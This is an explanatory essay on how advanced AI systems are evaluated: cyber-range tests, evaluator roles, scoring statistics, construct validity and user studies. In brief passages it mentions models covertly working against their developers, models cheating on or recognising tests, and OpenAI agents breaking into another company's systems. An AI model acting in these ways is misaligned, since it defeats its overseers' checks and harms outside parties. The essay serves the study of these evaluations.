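# What counts as an evaluation of an advanced AI system, and who is responsible for what

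## How an AI evaluation works and who takes part

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence system is an organised attempt to learn what the system can do, how it behaves, or what harm could come from it. Companies that build advanced AI run evaluations before they release a product. Several governments have set up institutes to run their own, and a few dozen outside organisations specialise in the work. The results inform decisions about which products to release to the public and with what restrictions.

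People use the word "evaluation" for very different activities. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, had two OpenAI models attack a simulated company network and recorded whether they got in. Around the same time Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took on a different job inside OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will judge whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Both groups can truthfully say they evaluated OpenAI's AI, but a minister or customer who hears only that cannot tell whether anyone examined hacking skill, the company's monitoring, or both.

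It can also be unclear whether an evaluation tests a model or a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus the software, tools and safeguards through which people use it. A finding about one may not hold for the other. For example, a system may include a filter that blocks requests for malware, but the same model may write malware fluently without the filter.

### One test from question to publication

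Tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws show the whole sequence of an evaluation. They begin with a question, often one that an earlier test left open. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that runs from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, so the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* left open whether the model could attack a well-defended network, and that became the next question. France's national evaluation institute advises evaluators to settle, when they choose a question, which decision the answer will inform, for whom, and which results would change that decision, according to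 the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

"Hacking ability" is too loose to measure, so evaluators define a construct, the abstract property that the test is meant to capture. Finding a flaw in software and building an attack that uses it are separate skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against conflating them. In July 2026 the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, published results for the model Kimi K3 on a benchmark called ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench supplies the flaw and measures whether the model can develop a working exploit from it. A high score therefore does not show whether the model would have found the flaw.

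The next part of an evaluation is the tasks, and the easiest to run are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. A program can score them, but each one tests a single skill. To answer its harder question, the institute built Zero Energy, a replica of a fictional research company's network, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. The model starts on an attacker's machine with network access but no login. Its goal is to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division,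 and nobody deliberately built in a route to it.

An outside evaluator first depends on the developer for access. Public products carry safeguards against use for hacking, and an evaluator who wants to see the underlying skill needs them turned off. The AI Security Institute tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not describe performance in public deployment. Because the models worked through tools on a prepared machine, the institute was still testing a system rather than a bare model, though a different system from the one on sale.

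Once the evaluators have the model, they try to bring out what it can do by using better prompts, better tools, more attempts and more computation. This is called elicitation, and it can change results a great deal. On The Last Ones, the institute let models process up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. An evaluator who allowed a tenth as many tokens would have reported a weaker model. Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score.

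Scoring involves choices, such as whether to count only complete solutions or also partial progress. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 30% of its ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, across all ten. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Help Net Security reported that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post gave a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run. When answers are open-ended, evaluators often have another language model grade them against a rubric written by experts, and check a sample of the grades by hand.

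The institute called its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner could have helped the models. But the target was also easier than it should have been. No security team watched the network, one Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result therefore shows the models' minimum skill only under those conditions and does not carry over to real companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying that the results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

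Somebody then has to decide how to respond to the result. Haigh told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them. A developer with the same result might make its product refuse certain requests or postpone a release, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, and then test again after the fix. The last step is publication. The institute published a summary and a technical paper. Developers usually report their results in a "system card" that accompanies a new model, often with few details of the method. When outsiders do the testing, they may have to negotiate the text with the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

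### The parties and where they enter

AI evaluations can be classified by who carries them out, using the same labels as auditors in other fields. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own work and controls every step, from choosing the question to writing the system card. Most testing of advanced AI begins this way. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the obvious weakness of this arrangement at a 2024 workshop, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

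In a second-party assessment, a customer examines what it is buying. Business customers take part in the first step, by bringing their own question, and again in the decision. Their questions can have little to do with hacking. For example, a firm that wants AI to screen job applicants has to choose between missing few strong candidates and letting few weak ones through. This example comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that government institutes wrote together.

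Third-party evaluators are neither the developer nor its customer. They include government institutes and nonprofits such as METR, which studies the risks of autonomous AI, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. They need the developer to give them access and rarely have the power to decide what to do with the results, but they can carry out every other step. Being a third party does not guarantee independence. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reported. Each company counts as a third party in these tests, even though it was a direct competitor of the developer.

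Regulators and standards bodies seldom run tests of this kind. A regulator can set the questions developers must answer, and it can act on the answers. A standards body writes guidance on the steps in between, from construct to scoring. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted such a guide, AI 800-2, and the International Network based its own guide on it. NIST also includes CAISI, so it both writes guidance on testing and tests models.

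### What the result is for

A developer that wants to improve a product looks for failures and can keep them private. Someone who wants to compare models needs the same tasks and conditions for each, and a test hard enough to separate them. Zero Energy already separates the strongest models poorly, because both Astra models solved it every time and their results differ only in speed and cost.

To estimate risk, the evaluator tailors prompts and tools to each model to find the most it can do, which makes it hard to compare results between models. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists this trade-off among the questions the institute had not settled. If the results will inform a decision on release, they have to arrive before the launch date, and the developer needs to have decided in advance what score would be too high. Some of the tests should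 also cover the system as the public will use it, with safeguards on.

An evaluation can show compliance only against a written rule. In the same post, the institute judged the science too immature for outside testing to certify any system as safe, which limits what anyone could honestly put in a certificate. Informing the public depends mostly on the last step, specifically what the evaluators may publish and whether readers have reason to trust them.

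A result can mislead people who reuse it for a purpose it was not made for. Zero Energy is good evidence of the skill that would be available to an attacker who got past the safeguards, but poor evidence of what an ordinary subscriber could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, because the institute removed those safeguards.

### From benchmarks to evaluators inside companies

Long before chatbots existed, machine learning researchers used shared benchmarks, which are collections of questions or images with known answers, to compare models. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, ranked programs by how well they labelled photographs.

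From 2023, evaluators also tested for abilities that nobody wanted widely available, so a high score was a cause for concern. The UK institute began its cyber work that year by questioning models in chat. As models became too capable for the existing tests, it moved on to capture-the-flag challenges and then to simulated networks. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. These were still mostly tests of models. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) objected in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that existing methods focused almost exclusively on the model and so could miss what happens between people and AI, among many AI agents, and in society.

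Governments also began to test AI systems and cooperate on testing in the same period. The UK's AI Safety Institute had been building its testing team since November 2023 and soon agreed with its US counterpart to test jointly. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, governments declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to its mission statement (2024). The nine countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute. The network did the same in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation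 and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

In 2026 some evaluation work moved inside the AI companies. Between February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and pressure for outside scrutiny grew. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research,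 Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Evaluators working inside a company can examine its training runs, monitoring and safety practices, which test questions cannot cover.

### One word for the part and the whole

The word "evaluation" does not yet have a single agreed meaning. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guide, which defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model" and a "testing run" as a set of evaluations run on one or more models. According to a footnote, others often call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. Under the guide's definition, the Zero Energy network and its goal are an evaluation, whereas others would call them a benchmark and use "evaluation" for everything the institute did with them.

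The Network chose its definition "for simplicity", and it works well enough for a guide to automatically graded tests. But its members depart from the definition even in that guide, because they count human uplift studies as evaluations, though ones outside the guide's scope. In these studies, researchers give the tasks to people and measure how much better they do with AI than without.

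## Evaluation as measurement of what a model does

A good argument for the Network's short definition is that if an evaluation is a set of tasks presented to a model, two teams can run the same one, compare their scores and work out why they differ. To do that with "an evaluation of OpenAI", they would first have to agree which documents to read, whom to interview and what would count as a failing. On this narrow view, an evaluation is a defined procedure for measuring a model's behaviour. Someone who holds this view can accept that a company's conduct or a product's effect on schools matters more than any test score, but would want those things studied by other methods and under other names.

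A narrow procedure makes results easier to compare. In July 2026 NIST opened a programme in which outside experts submit datasets and developers submit models for testing on them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. NIST withholds the data from developers and tests every model under the same conditions with the same metrics, so a developer can learn how its model ranks. The first tasks come from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

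Other people can also repeat a narrow procedure, and repetition catches errors one team would miss. For example, a hosting company may run a compressed version of a model that performs worse, and an average score will not reveal this. The Network therefore advises evaluators to record the model version, host, exact test code and every setting, and to compare early results with published scores.

Finally, a standard needs steps that an outsider can check, and those are easier to write for one method at a time. NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, and its use is voluntary. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and said there that it expected to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation. Comments closed on 31 March, and the Network was still citing the initial draft in July. In November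 NIST published a draft for another method, the uplift study, under the heading *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" appears to stand for "super intelligence". On the narrow view, the field should expand this way, by adding a new procedure for each new kind of question and leaving the old procedures unchanged.

### The procedure in order

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well several models handle graduate-level science. Once the evaluator has decided what the results are for, the Network recommends preregistration, a practice from other sciences. The evaluator writes down the planned experiments and a draft of the report, and has both reviewed and approved before starting work on the models. This makes it harder to run several analyses and then treat the most favorable one as the original plan.

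The evaluator next defines the construct precisely, states what the definition leaves out and measures any component skills separately. "Good at science" is too vague, since it could mean recalling facts, working through a calculation or designing an experiment. The definition also limits later claims. If the construct is answering graduate-level science questions, a high score is not grounds for claiming that the model can do research.

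The evaluator then looks for a test. The Network's guide is for people who use existing tests and doesn't cover how to build new ones. The Network advises them to read individual questions where they can, and to note whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome people care about. Without a baseline, such as the score of human experts, evaluators can't tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. If the questions have circulated online, the model's training data may include the answers.

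The protocol covers the remaining decisions: which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. The Network wants every model scored the same way, but says that whether the prompts should also be identical depends on the objective. A table that mixes results from uniform and tailored prompts will mislead readers.

During elicitation, evaluators must not tune on the tasks they later score, so the Network recommends splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use two to five tasks to get familiar with the model, 70–80% to try out prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. They should also record the settings they tried and dropped. Evaluators who want to measure typical performance rather than the highest possible score still have to find settings that reflect how people would really use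 the model.

Multiple-choice questions need only an answer key for scoring, while written answers need a person or a language model to judge them. Evaluators also have to choose how to summarise the results, using an average for questions about typical performance or a worst-case figure for questions about risk. The Network acknowledges that deciding to automate the marking can bias people towards testing what a machine can mark easily instead of what they wanted to know.

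A score can also be wrong in ways that an average doesn't show, so evaluators read transcripts, the records of what the model received and produced. Failed runs deserve the most attention because the model may have misread the instructions, put a correct answer in the wrong format or refused in a way that looks like ignorance. Transcripts can also reveal cheating or signs that the model recognised the test. If there are too many transcripts to read, evaluators can have another model scan them, provided they check its results against human labels.

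### Reading a score of 60%

The last step is to report the result with its uncertainty. Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, a score of 60%. A different 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 53% to 67%. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks. If a second model scores 64% on another such sample, that is not enough to show that it is better. Evaluators can compare the two models more precisely by giving them the same tasks and comparing their results task by task.

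The three-way split makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator with 200 tasks keeps only 20% for the final score, the interval around 60% widens to about 45–75%, because only 40 tasks are left. Few models differ by enough for such a test to rank them. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator might therefore tune on 60 tasks and keep 140 for the final score, which gives an interval of about 52–68%.

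Long tasks make the problem worse, because evaluators can run them only a few times. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which is solid evidence that it can complete the task. But an exact 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

The interval covers only random sampling variation, not errors from a bad prompt, a faulty judge or tasks unlike anything in the real world. Evaluators also have to decide whether to estimate the model's accuracy on these particular questions or on the wider population of similar ones, which carries more uncertainty. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate question difficulty as well as model ability, to data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases this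 method quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The number of attempts allowed can change a score far more than sampling error does. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a task will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. An evaluator who allows one attempt would report 10%, and one who allows ten and counts any success would report about 65%. Both scores are correct for the same model, because a score depends on the protocol as well as the model.

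That calculation assumes the model has the same 10% chance of solving every task. If it instead always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is still 10%, but nine more attempts at each task won't solve any more of them. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by running several attempts at each task and publishing the results task by task.

Which figure matters depends on how the model is used. An attacker who can see whether an attack worked, and can try again, needs only one success. A hospital needs the model to be right every time, and a model that is right in 90% of independent cases will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the AI 800-2 draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough as an objective and urged NIST to treat reliability as equally important. A narrow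 procedure can accommodate this, because reliability is still a property of a model's behaviour, and measuring it mostly takes repeated runs and a different summary figure.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

So far the examples have been capability tests, which measure what a model can do. A propensity test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as lying to a user or helping with a dangerous request. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark from Scale and NIST's AI centre (formerly CAISI) that should help government agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry. That risk depends on both capability and propensity. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses poses a different problem from one that is willing to explain but gets the chemistry wrong.

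Capability tests and propensity tests need different procedures. In a capability test, the evaluator tries to get the model to succeed, and one genuine success shows that it can do the task. Refusals obscure the result, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not know the answer. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do, so refusals are part of the result. If an evaluator pushes a model hard to lie and it lies in 40% of runs, that figure mostly reflects the pressure applied. The result depends on which situations the evaluator chose, and it describes ordinary use only if those situations resemble it.

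Rare behaviour is also hard to measure by sampling. If a model does nothing wrong in 200 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Over a million conversations, that would be 15,000 incidents. A capability test with 200 tasks is often useful, but a propensity test of the same size can miss a behaviour that would appear daily in a popular product.

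The Network leaves propensity tests out of its guide. It also leaves out:

- red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a system's safeguards;
- agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps;
- expert assessments of whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level;
- uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, which it describes only as an emerging field.

The Network chose automated tests because new third-party evaluators will probably run them first, and it says it may cover the other kinds later. Many of the steps carry over to agentic tests, and the Network refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guides for those. But its guide does not fully cover Zero Energy, where models spent hours working through a simulated network, or any study of whether a model would misbehave unprompted. The most developed procedure therefore covers the tests that are easiest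 to run, while governments often need the other kinds to answer their most pressing questions. This gap in the guidance does not refute the narrow view, since a propensity test is also a set of tasks presented to a model.

### Tests that do not measure what they name

A more damaging objection is that a procedure can be comparable, repeatable and standardised and still measure the wrong thing. If scores on a test of "reasoning" depend mostly on memory, running the test more carefully will measure memory more precisely. This objection comes from measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to turn abstract ideas into numbers.

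Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for this problem in papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut 46,114 papers to 2,189, and a language model helped to screen out the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They recorded how each paper defined what it measured, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what it claimed.

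Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The definition of "harmlessness" is a typical example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The 53–67% interval above assumes that tasks are drawn at random, but only 17.1% of the papers drew any of theirs that way, so the simple formula behind it is an idealisation for most published benchmarks.

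Bean and colleagues use AIME, a school mathematics contest that evaluators often give to language models, to show how a benchmark score can mislead. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models struggle more with large numbers, and a good score on AIME would not predict how well they handle them. The reviewers judged GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, generally valid for measuring grade-school mathematics, but objected to treating its results as a measure of "logical reasoning".

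These figures are good evidence about how researchers build and report benchmarks, but weaker evidence about how many benchmarks fail, because a paper may omit the argument for a sound test. The experts also relied on judgement. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covered conference papers, so it missed tests that AI companies released without peer review.

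*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the pattern. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy and ideology, and have learned to separate four levels. The first is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that states which observable things count. The third is the instruments, such as questions, marking guides and classifiers, and the fourth is the measurements. The paper argues that machine learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third, without explicitly defining the concept.

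Their main example is text that demeans social groups. If a team skipped the second level, it might ask paid annotators to flag "demeaning" outputs, and each annotator would use their own definition. If it took the levels in order, it would first choose the groups, then list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and only then decide who should count them and how. Because the list is in plain language, people from those groups can object to it, for example by pointing out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational". That omission would be much harder for them to find in a trained classifier.

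Tests of mathematics have the same weakness. Wallach and colleagues note that the benchmark MATH is built around problem-solving ability, and FrontierMath around what AI might contribute to mathematical research. People use both to measure "mathematical reasoning", although a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Wallach and colleagues also cite a finding that scores on some mathematics tests correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data, though the frequency of those numbers should have nothing to do with reasoning.

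Two consequences create difficulties for the narrow view. First, choosing a definition means choosing whose understanding of the word will count, so part of an apparently technical procedure is open to political dispute. Second, a test is valid only for a particular use. Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use a test in a new context, so no standards body could approve a benchmark once and for all.

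### Writing validity into the procedure

A defender of the narrow view can reply that these are complaints about bad procedures, and that better ones can include the missing steps. The Network has already begun to add them. It cites both papers, and its instructions on constructs repeat items from the checklist of Bean and colleagues almost word for word. Under these instructions, evaluators must define the construct, state its scope, separate its components, give reasons for the choice of tasks and metrics, and compare the test with existing ones. Anyone who does this will have recorded much of what Wallach and colleagues found missing.

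Evaluators can also test part of validity with data. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should not track each other too closely (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking both with a latent factor model. In its basic form, the score of model i on benchmark j is

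score = aⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + error,

where aⱼ reflects how easy the benchmark is, θᵢ is the model's hidden ability and λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability. Given enough models and benchmarks, a statistician can estimate all three from a table of scores. If four mathematics benchmarks depend strongly on one shared ability and a fifth barely does, the fifth is probably measuring something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the same two ideas to 56 benchmarks.

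Agreement between tests does not prove that they measure the intended ability, though. Five mathematics benchmarks could agree because they all reward the same memorised material. Discriminant validity is harder to establish because newer and larger models tend to improve at many things at once, which makes scores on unrelated tests rise together.

The reply therefore succeeds in part. A standard can require evaluators to define the construct, hold back tasks, report intervals and publish evidence of validity, and an outsider can check that they did. It is much harder to write a rule for how much evidence is enough. The Network sets no threshold, and Wallach and colleagues concede that there is no definitive answer, though they say high-stakes uses should require more evidence. Someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether the stated reasons are sound.

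The narrow view is easy to defend when an evaluator reports that a model solved 60% of 200 science questions under a stated protocol, but much harder to defend when someone infers from that result that the model reasons like a graduate scientist. The Network placed the interpretation of results outside the scope of its guide.

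## Evaluation that includes users and society

A health ministry cannot learn from a test of medical knowledge whether people with chest pain who ask a chatbot will call an ambulance, even if the test has a precise construct, fresh questions and a narrow confidence interval. That depends on what people type, whether they believe the reply and what they would have done otherwise. On the broad view of evaluation, harm comes from particular people using a system in particular circumstances, so testing a model alone cannot show that it is safe.

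Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this view in detail in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They count any measurement of a system's performance or impact as evaluation. Their argument comes from safety engineering. Engineers can check each part of a tightly controlled process for faults and add up the results, but this fails where people and software interact freely, because the way the parts combine can cause an accident.

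They therefore divide evaluation into three layers, each of which adds context. Capability evaluation covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and energy use. Human interaction evaluation covers what people try to do with the system, whether it works for them and how it affects them. Systemic impact evaluation covers institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

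### False medical advice at each layer

At the capability layer, an evaluator gives the model a medical case and marks the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested three models this way in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, using ten cases written by doctors. In each case, someone at home has to choose between five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right option 56.3% of the time. From these results alone, an evaluator would have reported that the models were excellent at diagnosis and mediocre at triage.

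The same study then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of the models or to do whatever they would normally do at home, which for most meant searching the web or relying on what they knew. People with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right option in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

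The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, and users often left the right suggestion out of their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

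Tests without real users did not predict these results. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while participants using that model scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results. The models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all now old, so the percentages do not describe the chatbots of late 2026, but they do show how much results can fall when ordinary people are involved.

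A newer trial had more encouraging results. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App, compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the plain chatbot's and about as safe, and the agents' users more often felt prepared. But every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better than having none, and feeling prepared does not necessarily make people healthier.

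Evaluation at the systemic layer covers effects on whole populations and health services. Emergency departments might fill with people alarmed by a chatbot, or patients might stop trusting doctors who contradict it. One error in a popular model could also reach everyone who uses it.

A trial in Kenya comes closer to these questions, although it tested a tool for clinicians instead of one for patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers judged the notes and treatment plans better in the AI group. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjusting for clinician and clinic. One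 reason may be that the officers didn't use good advice. Reviewers judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 19.5% of them.

Even a trial of this size can miss rare harms, just as a few hundred test runs can miss a model's rare misbehaviour. Simulations reported by Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events.

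### Uplift trials, field studies and monitoring

An uplift trial needs a comparison group with ordinary resources, such as internet access. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used one to test whether AI could help beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants each worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no protocols and no training except in safety and the use of AI.

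Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference and better evidence against a very large effect. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

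Beginners gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, although the models often did even better on their own. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. Zhang's participants had to produce answers that could be scored, while Hong's had to keep cells alive. An evaluator who includes people but gives them the wrong task can still get a misleading result.

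Field studies follow people in everyday life and can reveal delayed effects. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* describes research that tracked 27,000 Chinese pupils, about 80% of whom used AI. After six months the users' homework scores had risen by 18%, but in exams they scored 20% below classmates who did not use it. Measuring homework alone would have shown only a benefit. The pupils chose whether to use AI, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. The lower exam scores were also concentrated among users who rushed their homework.

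Monitoring after release can pick up uses that nobody thought to test. Weidinger and colleagues recommend watching how people use a system, logging incidents and giving anyone who suffers harm a quick way to report it. But monitoring usually lacks a comparison group, which makes causes hard to establish. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was good evidence. The companies that run an application also hold most of the data on its use.

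### Separate traditions under one name

Experts have disagreed about whether evaluation covers only tests of the model and its outputs or also studies of its effects on users or society. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found this split when it interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society between January and April 2024 for *Under the radar?* (2024). The experts also disagreed about how evaluation relates to auditing. Two called evaluation part of an audit, and two said the reverse. The institute took the broad view of evaluation and concluded that safety "cannot be tested in a vacuum".

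*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) finds the disagreement throughout the research literature. It classifies more than 125 papers by goal, method and academic background, and identifies six traditions.

| Tradition | Main aim | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on standard tasks | 57% |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 14% |
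| Construct-oriented | Measure underlying abilities | 12% |
| "Evals" | Find dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Establish guarantees of reliable operation | 7.9% |
| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use a system | 3.2% |

Some papers belong to two traditions, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Burden and colleagues also picked papers for variety, so the figures only roughly reflect the balance of the field. Still, only four papers studied real-world impact.

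These differences are easy to miss because people use the same terms for different evaluations. Burden and colleagues note that a regulator and a business may both ask for a "capability evaluation", but the regulator wants to know whether a system is safe to release and the business wants to know whether it can automate a job. Either could receive a competent report that covers what the other needed to know.

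### How much of the wider scope anyone covers

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of in October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and 75% dealt with text. They found four for audio and none for video.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders report on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published later, most of them by outsiders. A topic scored 0 if the report did not cover it and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation. On average, developers scored 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

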